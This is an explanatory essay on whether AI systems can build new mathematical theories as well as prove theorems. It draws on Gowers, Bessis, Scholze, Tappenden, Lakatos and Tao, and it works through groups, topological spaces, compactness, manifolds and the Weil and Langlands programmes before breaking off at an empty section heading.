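# Can AI build new mathematical theories, and could people understand them?

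## How does building a theory differ from proving a theorem?

A mathematical theory is a body of definitions, basic theorems, standard methods and examples that lets people state and answer many questions within one framework. Building a theory means choosing the definitions and developing the basic theorems. Proving a theorem is a narrower task, because it starts from a question that someone has already stated precisely.

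AI systems can now prove theorems at the highest level, which is a narrower task than building a theory. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* reports that from about the middle of May 2026 they could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. That November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Whether AI can also build theories is less settled.

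### The basic vocabulary

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof, as a starting point. A definition fixes the meaning of a term. For example, a prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A conjecture is a precise statement that people think is true but nobody has proved. A proof is a chain of steps that leads from axioms, definitions and earlier results to a new statement, and a statement with a proof is a theorem. By the early 1900s, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026), mathematicians had settled on which axioms to use. Most of the growth in mathematics since then has come through new definitions and theorems.

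A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the most used, and Mathlib is its shared library. To prove a theorem in Lean, a person or an AI system imports the definitions and earlier theorems that the argument needs, then writes the statement and its proof in Lean's language. Once Lean has checked the proof, the theorem can go into the library for others to use. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Michael Rothgang counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically by software, and 770 contributors. The checking relies on one small component, the kernel, which every proof must pass. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recommends in *Riemann con leche* (2026) also running proofs through several independent checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug.

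These tools check proofs, but they don't check whether a definition is worth having. Lean will accept a pointless definition as long as it follows the language's rules. A group of Mathlib's users therefore decides which definitions to include and how to write them. The QED Manifesto of 1994, an earlier attempt to digitise mathematics, soon ran into arguments over the same questions. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University told Quanta Magazine that the group has to settle on one option even in the many cases where there is no single correct one. A bad choice is also hard to undo, because proofs that relied on the old definition may fail with the new one.

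### An example: groups

A group is a collection of things with a rule that combines any two of them into another member of the collection. The rule has to meet three conditions. Combining three members in a row gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. One member, the neutral one, leaves any member it is combined with unchanged. Each member has an inverse, and combining the two gives the neutral member. The whole numbers, including the negative ones, form a group under addition, with 0 as the neutral member. The rearrangements of a pack of cards also form a group, as do the eight symmetries of a square (four rotations, counting the one that does nothing, and four reflections). In both cases, combining two members means doing one after the other.

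The definition doesn't mention numbers, cards or squares, so whatever follows from it holds for all of them. One consequence is that a group has only one neutral member. If e and f are both neutral, combining e with f gives f, because e changes nothing, and it also gives e, because f changes nothing, so e and f are the same. A less obvious consequence is Lagrange's theorem, which says that if a finite group contains a smaller group, the size of the smaller one divides the size of the larger. So there is no group of three among the eight symmetries of the square. Applied to multiplication of the nonzero remainders after division by a prime p, the same theorem implies that p divides a^(p−1) − 1 whenever p does not divide a (7 divides 2^6 − 1, which is 63). Pierre de Fermat stated that fact in 1640, long before anyone defined a group.

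A slightly different definition would have lost much of this. Without the demand for inverses, the numbers −1, 0 and 1 under multiplication would count as a group. They contain a smaller system of the same kind, 0 and 1, whose size, 2, does not divide 3, so Lagrange's theorem would fail. Neither definition is true or false, so a theory-builder has to judge whether the extra theorems that come from requiring inverses matter more than the examples the requirement excludes.

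Henri Poincaré called mathematics "the art of giving the same name to different things". In *Quotations in Context*, Molinsky traces the remark to an address for the 1908 congress of mathematicians in Rome. The remark fits Poincaré's own use of groups. According to *Poincaré and the idea of a group*, he used the idea in number theory, physics and his work on three-dimensional spaces, but he seldom needed deep theorems about groups and usually needed only to know that there was a group.

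### Problem-solvers and theory-builders

Mathematicians disagree about whether building theories or solving problems matters more. The usual reference for this disagreement is Timothy Gowers's essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, written around 2000. Gowers asks readers whether they solve problems to understand mathematics better, or try to understand mathematics so that they can solve more problems. He thinks most mathematicians would see truth in both, but that many would not give them equal weight.

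Gowers's example of a theory-builder is Michael Atiyah, who said in a 1984 interview that he had practically never started out with a particular goal, other than understanding mathematics. Atiyah talked to people, noticed connections and followed up whatever emerged. The example of a problem-solver is Paul Erdős, who left an enormous number of problems and solutions and is less associated with theory. Gowers uses the labels to describe priorities and calls it ridiculous to claim that anyone does only one sort of work. The philosopher David Corfield (2007) also urges care with the labels in a blog post that shares the essay's title, *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*.

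Theories are more likely to be remembered than individual theorems. Gowers, following Atiyah, argues that mathematicians produce far more than anyone can retain, so the results that last are those that later generations can organise and explain concisely. He maintains that his own subject, combinatorics, which deals largely with finite arrangements and networks, does have organising ideas, although many outsiders see it as a collection of separate puzzles. He says these ideas are mostly loose principles that people pick up from proofs.

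His example is a proof by Erdős. If every pair of points is joined by a red or blue line, Ramsey's theorem guarantees that, with enough points, some k of them will have lines of only one colour between them. Erdős showed that 2^(k/2) points are not enough, without constructing a colouring. When k is 10, that makes 32 points. Any ten of them have 45 lines between them, so if a coin toss decides each line's colour, the chance that all 45 match is 2 in 2^45, or about 1 in 17.6 trillion. There are about 64.5 million ways to pick ten points out of 32, so the expected number of one-coloured sets is about 0.000004. Since that is less than one, some colouring must have none.

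Erdős's bound has few applications. Gowers says the argument is famous because it opened the way to random methods throughout combinatorics. Its general principle is to try choosing an arrangement at random when the best one seems likely to be evenly spread out. The proof needed no new definition, yet people who absorb this principle can solve problems that had looked impossible to them.

Problem-solving becomes more like theory-building when a loose principle can be made exact. One such principle is that every network consists of a few random-like pieces. Making it exact requires a definition of "random-like" for two sets of points (roughly, any sizeable part of one set has about the expected number of links to any sizeable part of the other). The principle then becomes a theorem, Endre Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which people in the field use repeatedly. Gowers had also spent many months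 on the upper bound in Ramsey's theorem, because he thought a solution would almost certainly introduce a major new technique. He wanted theory-builders and problem-solvers to collaborate more because he had heard theory-builders complain of problems that no known tool could solve and that came down to difficult combinatorics, which is the kind of work that attracts problem-solvers.

Calculus is a larger example of problems prompting a theory. Quanta Magazine recounts that people used it for about 150 years with only vague notions of the infinitely small. Then, in the early 19th century, they found infinite sums and jagged curves that contradicted their intuition. Augustin-Louis Cauchy, Karl Weierstrass and others wrote exact definitions of terms such as "limit" to deal with those particular problems, and the field of analysis grew out of those definitions.

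### A theorem that two definitions made easy

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, an April 2026 essay, the former research mathematician David Bessis describes the same thing from his own experience. He considers Theorem 0.5 of an old preprint his second-best result, and he calls it "shockingly easy to prove".

Bessis's preprint *Garside categories, periodic loops and cyclic sets* concerns Garside groups. These include the braid groups, whose elements are the ways of braiding a fixed number of strings. A Garside group has a special element, called the Garside element, and every other element has a standard form built around it, which makes many calculations easy. Specialists wanted the same convenience for periodic elements, those with some power equal to a power of the Garside element. Some hoped that any periodic element could itself serve as the Garside element if the group were described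 differently.

Bessis's answer was "Almost!". He had no definite counterexample, but he doubted the statement because he thought groups were the wrong language for it, so he moved to groupoids. The members of a groupoid are arrows between points, and two arrows combine only if the second starts where the first ends. A group is a groupoid with a single point. Bessis defined Garside structures for groupoids in Definition 2.4. Definition 9.3 is part of a construction that turns any such structure into an equivalent one with more points and more symmetry. In Theorem 0.5, he answered a version of the original question by proving that, under one extra condition, any periodic loop (an arrow that returns to its starting point) corresponds to a Garside element in one of the enlarged structures, up to a standard change of viewpoint called conjugation.

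Once the preliminaries are in place, the proof takes a few pages. The preliminaries were also easy, since they consisted of rewriting about a dozen classical papers in the new language. Bessis says the hard part was sensing that something like Theorem 0.5 should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. He considers the language, especially the two definitions, the real innovation.

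This is Bessis's own account of his work, given about two decades later. The preprint supports his claim that the rewriting took little work. He wrote there that everything carried over "at essentially no cost", and he left out most of the proofs. The definitions mattered as much as he says, but he was not the only person to develop them. He credited Daan Krammer with introducing Garside groupoids and presented his own axioms as a simple variant. The construction around Definition 9.3 turned out to be essentially equivalent to one that Bökstedt, Hsiang and Madsen had made in algebraic K-theory, a distant field.

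Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, has described a similar experience in a passage that Bessis quotes. For a long time Scholze had a rough idea of a kind of geometric object that he later called a diamond. Finding the name took months, perhaps a year, and writing down the correct definition took another two or three years. He says the proofs were by far the easier part of the resulting paper. He adds that nobody finds the right definitions by pure thought, and that mathematicians first need problems where progress requires a new concept.

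### What mathematicians get credit for

Bessis never submitted the preprint to a journal. He used Definition 9.3 in another paper to prove a classical conjecture in his field, and that paper made his reputation. He now says that, as the prover of the conjecture, he was a "social parasite" on himself as the author of the definitions. More generally, he claims that mathematicians get credit for theorems and hardly any for definitions. He half-jokingly lists the profession's unwritten rules, including that "definitions are worth zero points", that explaining known results counts against you, and that the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems.

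He thinks the arrangement worked well for a long time. People could rarely prove a hard conjecture without a new idea, so a proof was good evidence that its author had one, and proofs are much easier to judge than ideas. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March 2026 interview in which Terence Tao gave a similar reason for valuing the Riemann hypothesis: mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. If a machine can prove the theorem some other way, the proof is weaker evidence of a new idea.

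It is unclear how far the claim about credit holds. Álvaro Gutiérrez (2026), in *A critique of the mathematical economy*, finds the comparison of theorems with currency evocative but limited, and notes that neither paper counts nor citations alone are enough to judge a researcher's quality. A mathematics professor who commented on Bessis's essay did not recognise the attitude in colleagues. Gowers complained of nearly the opposite, that theory-building subjects were the fashionable ones and that people in them regarded combinatorics as peripheral. Both Bessis and Gowers could be right if a field gets its standing from its theories while hiring committees rank the people in it by their theorems. But Bessis gives no figures on hiring, so his claim is best read as testimony from a former insider.

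### Three separate questions

To build a theory, a machine would have to choose good definitions, and it has no automatic way to check them as a proof assistant checks proofs. Bessis says that concept-building in general has no objective test. In April he saw a real possibility that AI would come to dominate problem-solving long before it was any good at building concepts.

The link between Bessis's construction and algebraic K-theory existed before he noticed it, and he suspects that the literature contains a huge number of similar links. Language models are well placed to find them, since a professional mathematician has typically read only a few hundred of the millions of papers. But a machine that notices how an old concept in one field solves an old problem in another has not built a theory, and a good theory can also stay within one field.

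The topologist William Thurston regarded clarity and understanding as the whole product of mathematics. By that standard, a theory that nobody can follow is worth little, however useful it may be to other machines. *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) contains a scenario in which an AI company produces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis two million lines long, and mathematicians can only protest that it is unintelligible. By Bessis's account, the scenario was written before the real proof appeared on 20 November. That proof ran to 17 million lines.

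## What do definitions such as topological space and manifold do for mathematicians?

A topological space is a set of points together with a choice of which of its subsets count as "open". A manifold is a topological space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point. Mathematicians took about eighty years, from the 1850s to the 1930s, to arrive at these definitions, and undergraduates now learn both. The easiest way to see what mathematicians gain from the two definitions is to follow how the definition of continuity changed.

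### Three definitions of continuity

Informally, a function is continuous if small changes in the input make only small changes in the output. The 19th-century definition for functions of real numbers makes this exact. A function f is continuous at a if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |f(x) − f(a)| < ε whenever |x − a| < δ. Here ε is a tolerance for the output, and δ is a tolerance for the input that guarantees it. For example, f(x) = x² is continuous at a = 3. Since x² − 9 = (x − 3)(x + 3), and x + 3 is below 7 when x is within 1 of 3, the choice δ = ε/7 works for any ε up to 7. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a is not continuous there, because no δ works for ε = 1/2.

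This definition uses subtraction only to measure how far apart two numbers are, so the second definition replaces subtraction with a general notion of distance. A metric space is any set with a distance d(x, y) that is zero when x = y and positive otherwise, is the same in both directions, and never exceeds the length of a detour through a third point. With d(x, a) in place of |x − a|, the old definition is otherwise unchanged, and the points no longer have to be numbers. They could be continuous curves over the interval from 0 to 1, with the largest vertical gap between two curves as their distance. Taking the area under a curve is then a continuous function, with δ = ε, because if two curves are less than δ apart, their areas differ by less than δ.

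The third definition drops distance as well. In a metric space, a set is open if each of its points has a ball around it (all the points within some positive distance) that lies inside the set. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 form an open set on the line. If we add the endpoint 1, the set is no longer open, because every ball around 1 contains numbers greater than 1.

The function f is continuous at every point exactly when, for each open set V of outputs, the inputs that f sends into V also form an open set. First, suppose f meets the ε-δ condition and sends x into V. Since V is open, it contains a ball of some radius ε around f(x), and f sends a ball of some radius δ around x into that ε-ball. The δ-ball therefore lies in the set of inputs that f sends into V, so that set is open. Conversely, suppose the open-set condition holds, and let V be the ball of radius ε around f(a). The inputs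 that f sends into V form an open set containing a, so they include a ball around a, and its radius is the δ that the ε-δ condition requires.

This criterion refers only to open sets, so mathematicians could make it the definition and stop asking where the open sets came from. A topological space is a set X with a collection of subsets, the open sets, that obeys three axioms:

1. The empty set and X itself are open.
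2. The union of any number of open sets is open.
3. The intersection of two open sets is open.

The third axiom extends to any finite number of sets but not to infinitely many. On the real line, the open intervals from −1/n to 1/n, for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on, have only the point 0 in common, and a single point is not an open set there.

Without distance, the open interval from −1 to 1 and the entire line are the same space, because the function x/(1 − x²) matches their points one to one and is continuous in both directions. Mathematicians call such a match a homeomorphism. Length has no meaning in topology, and neither does the question of whether a single δ works at all points at once. But mathematicians no longer have to choose a metric when the choice doesn't affect continuity. Straight-line distance in the plane and distance along a grid of streets, for example, give the same open sets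 and so the same continuous functions. The definition of a topological space also covers useful spaces whose open sets do not come from any distance, such as the set of all functions from the line to itself with closeness judged at finitely many points at a time.

### What compactness does

An open cover of a space is a collection of open sets that together contain all its points. A space is compact if every open cover includes finitely many sets that still cover the space. The set of numbers above 0 and up to 1 is not compact, since the open intervals from 1/n to 2, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, cover it, but any finite number of them misses some numbers near 0.

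The interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints is compact. Suppose it had an open cover in which no finite number of sets covered the whole interval. Then no finite number of them would cover at least one half of the interval, or at least one half of that half, and so on. These shrinking intervals close in on a single point c. Some open set in the cover contains c and a little of the line on either side, so it contains one of the shrinking intervals. That one set covers an interval we chose because no finite number of sets could cover it, which is a contradiction.

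The theorem that makes compactness so useful has a short proof. If f is continuous and X is compact, then the image f(X) is compact. To prove this, we start with any open cover of f(X). For each set in the cover, the points that f sends into it form an open set in X, and these open sets cover X. Because X is compact, finitely many of them cover X, and the corresponding sets in the original cover contain all of f(X).

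The extreme value theorem of calculus follows almost at once. It says that a continuous function on an interval with both endpoints reaches a greatest value. Let K be the set of the function's values, which is compact by the earlier theorem. Suppose K had no greatest member. Then every number in K would lie below some other member t of K, so the sets "all numbers below t", one for each t in K, would cover K. Because K is compact, finitely many of these sets would also cover it. But the largest t among them is in K and lies in none of them, which is a contradiction.

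The last two steps don't depend on the domain being an interval, so the result holds for a continuous function on any nonempty compact space, such as the surface of a sphere. Some of the work of proving it is in the halving argument, and much of it went into finding the definition of compactness. *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, by the philosopher Jamie Tappenden, quotes a textbook by Michael Spivak that makes a similar point about Stokes' theorem, a central result of advanced calculus. Spivak says the theorem is trivial because its terms "have been properly defined", and adds that it has significant consequences.

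### Manifolds and the sphere

A chart is a homeomorphism between an open part of a space and an open part of n-dimensional flat space, so it gives each point in its region n coordinates. *From Euclid to Riemann and Beyond* (2019) gives the modern definition of an n-dimensional manifold as a topological space in which every point lies in the region of some chart and any two points have open sets around them that do not overlap. Where two charts overlap, a transition map converts one set of coordinates into the other. The manifold is smooth if all its transition maps can be differentiated any number of times.

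The sphere x² + y² + z² = 1 needs only two charts. The first gives every point (x, y, z) except the north pole the coordinates u = x/(1 − z) and v = y/(1 − z). These coordinates mark where the straight line from the north pole through the point meets the plane of the equator. The second chart does the same from the south pole, with 1 + z in place of 1 − z. On the overlap, the transition map sends (u, v) to (u/(u² + v²), v/(u² + v²)). This formula is smooth except at (0, 0), which represents the south pole, where the second chart does not apply, so the sphere is a smooth manifold.

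One chart could not cover the sphere, and we can use the theorems above to prove it. The sphere is compact, so its image in the plane would be compact, and by the extreme value theorem the image would have a point furthest to the right. But the image of a chart is open, so it would also contain a small disc around that point, including points further right.

Smooth transition maps make calculus possible on a curved space. Two people who differentiate the temperature on a sphere in different charts get different numbers, because the charts stretch the surface differently. But they agree on whether the temperature has a derivative at a given point, and the transition map converts one person's answer into the other's.

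### From Riemann to Whitney

In his 1854 lecture *On the Hypotheses Which Lie at the Bases of Geometry*, Bernhard Riemann discussed spaces with any number of dimensions and reduced specifying a position in such a space to specifying quantities. This is the idea of coordinates, but without an exact definition of the spaces to which they apply. In the 1890s, Henri Poincaré worked with two definitions of a manifold. According to *Mathematics, physics and philosophy in Riemann's work and beyond* (2017), the first was close to treating a manifold as part of a larger flat space, and the second was closer to the modern definition by charts.

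Hermann Weyl and Felix Hausdorff took the next step without knowing of each other's work. The historian Erhard Scholz recounts in *Mathematical modernity, goal or problem?* (2022) that in the winter of 1911–12 both were lecturing on functions of complex numbers, Weyl in Göttingen and Hausdorff in Bonn. Both had to deal with Riemann surfaces, which then had only a vague definition. David Hilbert had earlier characterised the plane by matching the whole plane at once with pairs of numbers. Weyl required such a match only near each point, and in a 1913 book he gave the first definition of a manifold, though only for two dimensions. Hausdorff noticed that the neighbourhoods of points obeyed a few simple rules and asked what followed from the rules alone. By the summer of 1912 he had four rules, essentially the axioms for topological spaces that he published in 1914.

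Weyl's definition did not require two different points to have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, although his proofs assumed it. Without that condition, a line with two separate zeros would qualify as a manifold, and the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … would approach both zeros. Scholz reports that Weyl added the missing axiom only in the 1950s. The omission had done little harm in the meantime, presumably because the surfaces Weyl cared about satisfied the condition.

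*The Origins of Complex Geometry in the 19th Century* (2015) credits Oswald Veblen and J. H. C. Whitehead with the precise definition of a smooth manifold in any number of dimensions, and Hassler Whitney used it in 1936. Whitney proved that every smooth manifold, given a mild extra condition, fits inside a flat space of higher dimension. This result justified one of Poincaré's definitions and let mathematicians use whichever description suited the problem.

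Weyl thought that Hausdorff's approach missed what a continuous space is, because such a space "cannot be smashed into a set of isolated elements", in Scholz's translation. He never found a replacement that satisfied him. Mathematicians adopted the set-based definition anyway, and its later use is a better argument for it than any answer to Weyl's complaint.

The Poincaré conjecture shows why mathematicians had to settle the definition of "manifold". The conjecture is that every compact three-dimensional manifold in which any loop can shrink to a point is homeomorphic to the three-dimensional sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from a fixed point in four-dimensional space. This covers all such manifolds, including ones that nobody has constructed, so without a definition nobody could tell what would count as a counterexample. Poincaré first claimed a version with a weaker condition than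 shrinking loops, then found a counterexample and asked the corrected question in 1904. Grigori Perelman's 2003 proof changes the manifold's geometry according to a differential equation, so it also requires smooth transition maps.

### Changing the theorem or changing the word

For a cube, the number of corners (V) minus the number of edges (E) plus the number of faces (F) is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that V − E + F was 2 for every solid he tried. This observation needed a new concept, the edge of a solid, and Imre Lakatos (1963) points out in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* that Euler had to invent a term for it. René Descartes had earlier written down two facts that together imply the formula, but he thought in terms of angles and faces and never combined the two facts.

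Lakatos wrote his essay as a classroom dialogue, with the real history in footnotes. The teacher presents a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. He imagines the solid as a hollow rubber surface, removes one face, and stretches the rest flat. V − E + F should now be 1, because one face is gone. He then draws diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. Next he removes the triangles one by one, from the outside in. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

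The pupils then produce solids for which the formula fails. One is a picture frame with mitred joints, which has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Without these joints, the front and back would each be a single ring-shaped face and the count would be 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so the word "face" also needs a definition. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Simon Lhuilier found that example in the 1810s after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection.

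Either the theorem or the definition of "polyhedron" has to change. A pupil called Delta always changes the definition. To exclude the hollow cube, Delta defines a polyhedron as a surface rather than a solid. To exclude the picture frame, Delta requires that through any point in space some plane must cut a polyhedron in a single polygon. Lakatos calls this monster-barring, and he took the picture-frame definition from an 1890 paper by Ernest de Jonquières. Another pupil sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which is roughly what Richard Baltzer had proposed in 1860.

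Lakatos's teacher rejects monster-barring because it deals with each counterexample separately and teaches nothing. A better response, which Lakatos calls lemma-incorporation, is to find the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and make it a condition of the theorem. A picture frame with one face removed will not stretch flat, so the theorem should cover only polyhedra that will stretch flat once a face is removed. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) notes that this condition picked out a class worth separating from the rest, the polyhedra that are homeomorphic to a sphere. Topology then made the exceptions part of a larger theorem. For a closed surface with g holes like a ring's, V − E + F = 2 − 2g, so the picture frame, with one hole, gives 0.

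That blog post mainly objects to Lakatos presenting his method of proofs and refutations as the way such changes happen. The history of topological spaces supports the objection. On Scholz's account, Hausdorff saw that the same few rules governed neighbourhoods in different settings and made those rules the object of study. He was not trying to rescue a theorem from counterexamples.

### What makes a definition fruitful

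Delta's definitions are plainly arbitrary in a way that "homeomorphic to a sphere" is not, but it is harder to explain why. According to Tappenden, a definition is fruitful when its consequences are significant. Every definition has infinitely many consequences, most of them worthless, but a consequence can be significant because it helps answer a "why?" question that mathematicians already have.

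His main example is the law of quadratic reciprocity, which concerns two different odd primes, p and q. A number counts as a square for a prime if it leaves the same remainder as some square number after division by that prime. Under the law, p is a square for q exactly when q is a square for p, unless both primes leave remainder 3 after division by 4, in which case exactly one of them is a square for the other. For example, 5 and 11 are squares for each other, while 7 is a square for 3 but 3 is not a square for 7. Carl Friedrich Gauss found eight proofs, and people kept looking for more because the proofs did not explain why two apparently unrelated questions should have linked answers.

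The Legendre symbol of n for an odd prime p is 0 if p divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n is a square for p and −1 if it is not. The symbol lets mathematicians write the law as one equation: the symbol of p for q times the symbol of q for p equals (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4). Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet also used it to cut the eight cases in one of Gauss's proofs to two. A sceptic could say that the symbol only hides the cases. Tappenden takes this objection seriously, because anyone can unify unrelated things by defining a word that covers them all. His example is a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn, built on the concept of being a milkshake or Saturn.

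He argues that whether the symbol is natural is a mathematical question, whose answer mathematicians had to discover. The symbol of a product is the product of the symbols. For example, 3 and 5 are not squares modulo 7, so each has the symbol −1, and their product, 15, has the symbol (−1) × (−1) = 1, which means it is a square. The symbol therefore maps the group of nonzero remainders to the two-member group of 1 and −1 in a way that preserves multiplication. Much later, Emil Artin proved a far more general reciprocity law using a function now called the Artin symbol. The Legendre symbol is a special case of that function, although nobody designed it to be one.

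The word "prime" has a similar history. At school, a prime is a number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Another definition says that a number p above 1 is prime if, whenever p divides a product, it divides one of the factors. The two definitions agree for ordinary whole numbers but not for numbers of the form a + b√−5, with a and b whole. Among these numbers, 2 has no proper factors, yet it divides 6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) without dividing either factor. The school definition had been correct for whole numbers for centuries, but the most important facts about primes turned out to depend on the second property, so specialists in algebraic number theory gave that property the word "prime" and called the first one "irreducible".

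One could object that these definitions are merely convenient for human minds. Tappenden replies that mathematicians' judgements about which definitions are better are at least as well founded as scientists' judgements about which classifications are better. In an earlier paper, *Proof Style and Understanding*, he likens dismissing such judgements as subjective to general scepticism about why our best theories should be true. He concedes that his reply does not work against someone who thinks all classification, in physics as well as mathematics, is a matter of convenience.

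A more practical difficulty is that evidence for a definition can take a long time to appear. By Tappenden's reckoning, nearly 200 years of reformulation separate Euler's work on reciprocity from Artin's law, so the person who introduced the Legendre symbol didn't have the best evidence for it. *History of mathematics illuminates philosophy of mathematics* (2024) treats fruitfulness as a prediction, usually tacit, that an approach will lead to further discoveries. This seems the better description of what a theory-builder does at the time. Because of the delay, Tappenden's account also can't serve directly as a test of a definition that a program has just produced.

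### Concepts as changes to a search

In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, the mathematician Asvin G. treats problem-solving as a search through possible moves and defines a concept as "anything that reshapes a search landscape". An implicit concept changes which moves the solver tries first, without changing which moves are available. Examples include a chess player's sense that a position looks dangerous and the preferences in the neural network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. An explicit concept adds moves that the solver could not previously express.

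Suppose someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A person who tries one arrangement after another learns almost nothing from each failure. The removed corners had the same colour, so 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement works. Mathematicians know in general to look for a quantity that the moves can't change, but Asvin G. stresses that the solver has to find the specific quantity for this problem.

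His second example is Königsberg, where seven bridges joined four pieces of land and people wondered whether a walk could cross each bridge exactly once. Euler saw that a walker who enters a piece of land must also leave it, so every piece except the start and the finish needs an even number of bridges. At most two pieces can therefore have an odd number, but all four did (5, 3, 3 and 3), so no such walk exists. Mathematicians now draw each piece of land as a vertex and call its number of bridges the vertex's degree. Scientific American's *How a classic bridge-crossing puzzle inspired new math* explains that this diagram discards the lengths of the bridges, the sizes of the landmasses and even their orientation. None of these affects whether the walk is possible, and topologists discard distance for much the same reason.

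Asvin G. claims that no amount of skill at choosing routes could have solved the Königsberg bridge problem, because the necessary computation did not exist in the language of routes. This is too strong for Königsberg alone, since seven bridges can be crossed in only 5,040 orders and a computer can rule out all of them in under a second. The claim is much more plausible for the general question, because no list of routes will settle every possible network, whereas counting odd degrees will. He makes a related distinction when he says that a concept that helps with only one problem is closer to a trick.

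He also thinks good concepts open new questions, so he rejects compression alone as a measure of their worth. Once mathematicians had the concept of a graph, they could ask how many colours a network needs, or what happens to V − E + F on a surface with holes. Compactness fits his account well, because nobody could argue "pull the cover back to X, pick finitely many sets, and push them forward" while continuity was a statement about ε and δ at one point.

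His conclusions about machines are less convincing. He writes that the concepts of large language models stay fixed during any single episode of reasoning, as AlphaGo's do during a game, and that they therefore cannot take Euler's step. A model's weights do stay fixed while it reasons. But he defines an explicit concept as a named addition to the language, and a model can write a new definition and use it in the next line. Fixed weights do not determine whether such definitions are any good.

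### Definitions as an inheritance

AI systems also start with definitions that people have already made. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on Terence Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, describes the last stage in the life of a result, which he calls canonicalization. Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". One example is the short proof of the extreme value theorem through compactness. Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one that AI tools are least able to optimise.

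He adds that AI's success in mathematics depends on this process, since its output is the training data for these tools. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he says a big reason for this success is that "for centuries, we've been building these canonical definitions". Mathlib defines continuity by open sets, so a system that writes a Lean proof about continuous functions also starts from concepts that Hausdorff's generation developed.

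It is hard to say how much of the success this explains, because the strong systems have all learned from the same existing mathematics. Peter Sarnak has proposed an experiment that would help. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes it, his "AlphaZero Test" would ask a theorem prover to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, with no access to outside data or theory. In its original form, the conjecture says that for every prime p, the coefficient of x^p in the expansion of x(1 − x)^24(1 − x²)^24(1 − x³)^24… is at most 2p^(11/2) in absolute value. A school pupil could check the first few cases. Pierre Deligne's 1974 proof relies on a large body of geometry, much of it definitions, that Alexander Grothendieck and others had spent years building. To pass Sarnak's test, a machine would have to invent a substitute for that geometry or find a proof that doesn't need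 it.

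## What does it mean for a theory to unify fields, and has a machine done it?

A theory unifies two fields when it brings their results under one set of definitions or links them by a precise dictionary. Mathematicians have done this in at least three ways: through a shared abstraction, a dictionary, and a long research programme guided by an analogy.

### Abstractions, dictionaries and analogies

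The definition of a group is a shared abstraction, since a theorem about all groups holds for numbers, cards and squares. To find such a definition, someone has to see which properties the examples share and be willing to drop the rest.

A dictionary leaves both fields as they are and adds rules for translating between them. René Descartes published a famous one in 1637. In its modern form, a point in the plane becomes a pair of numbers, a line or circle becomes an equation, and a crossing point becomes a common solution of two equations. Ancient Greek geometers wanted to construct, with ruler and compass, the side of a cube with twice the volume of a given cube. In coordinates, finding each new point where lines or circles cross means solving equations of degree 1 or 2. A chain of such steps can only produce numbers whose simplest equation has degree 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of 2. If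 the given cube has side 1, the required side is the cube root of 2, whose simplest equation, x³ = 2, has degree 3. So the construction is impossible, as Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837.

Sometimes people notice that two fields behave alike long before they have definitions that would explain why. André Weil's conjectures of 1949 came from such an analogy. For example, the curve y² + y = x³ − x² has four solutions when x and y are remainders after division by 2, and a further point "at infinity" makes five. The curve has 5, 5 and 25 points over the larger number systems with 4, 8 and 16 members, which also contain those two remainders. In each case, the number of points over the system with 2^k members is 2^k + 1 − α^k − β^k, where α and β are the complex numbers −1 + i and −1 − i, both of size √2.

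The complex solutions of the same equation form the surface of a ring. Topologists describe that surface by the numbers 1, 2 and 1, because it has one piece, two independent kinds of loop, and one closed two-dimensional sheet. The matching parts of the counting formula are the 1, the pair α^k and β^k, and the 2^k. Weil conjectured a similar match for a very wide class of equations, although a finite set of points has no shape in the ordinary sense. Grothendieck and others knew from the analogy what the missing definitions needed to do, and they built a geometry that includes a substitute for topology that applies to such sets. Deligne used this geometry to complete the proof in 1974.

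Robert Langlands started a larger programme of this kind in a 1967 letter to Weil. He proposed that counts of solutions in number theory should match the coefficients of certain highly symmetric functions from analysis. For the curve above, define a_p as p minus the number of solutions among remainders after division by the prime p. Then a_2 = −2, a_3 = −1 and a_5 = 1. Multiplying x(1 − x)²(1 − x²)²(1 − x³)²… by (1 − x^11)²(1 − x^22)²(1 − x^33)²… gives a series in which the coefficients of x², x³ and x⁵ are also −2, −1 and 1, and the agreement continues for every prime. The curve is an elliptic curve, and Andrew Wiles proved in 1995 that a large class of elliptic curves have matching functions of this sort, which was enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

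### Number systems, coverings and subgroups

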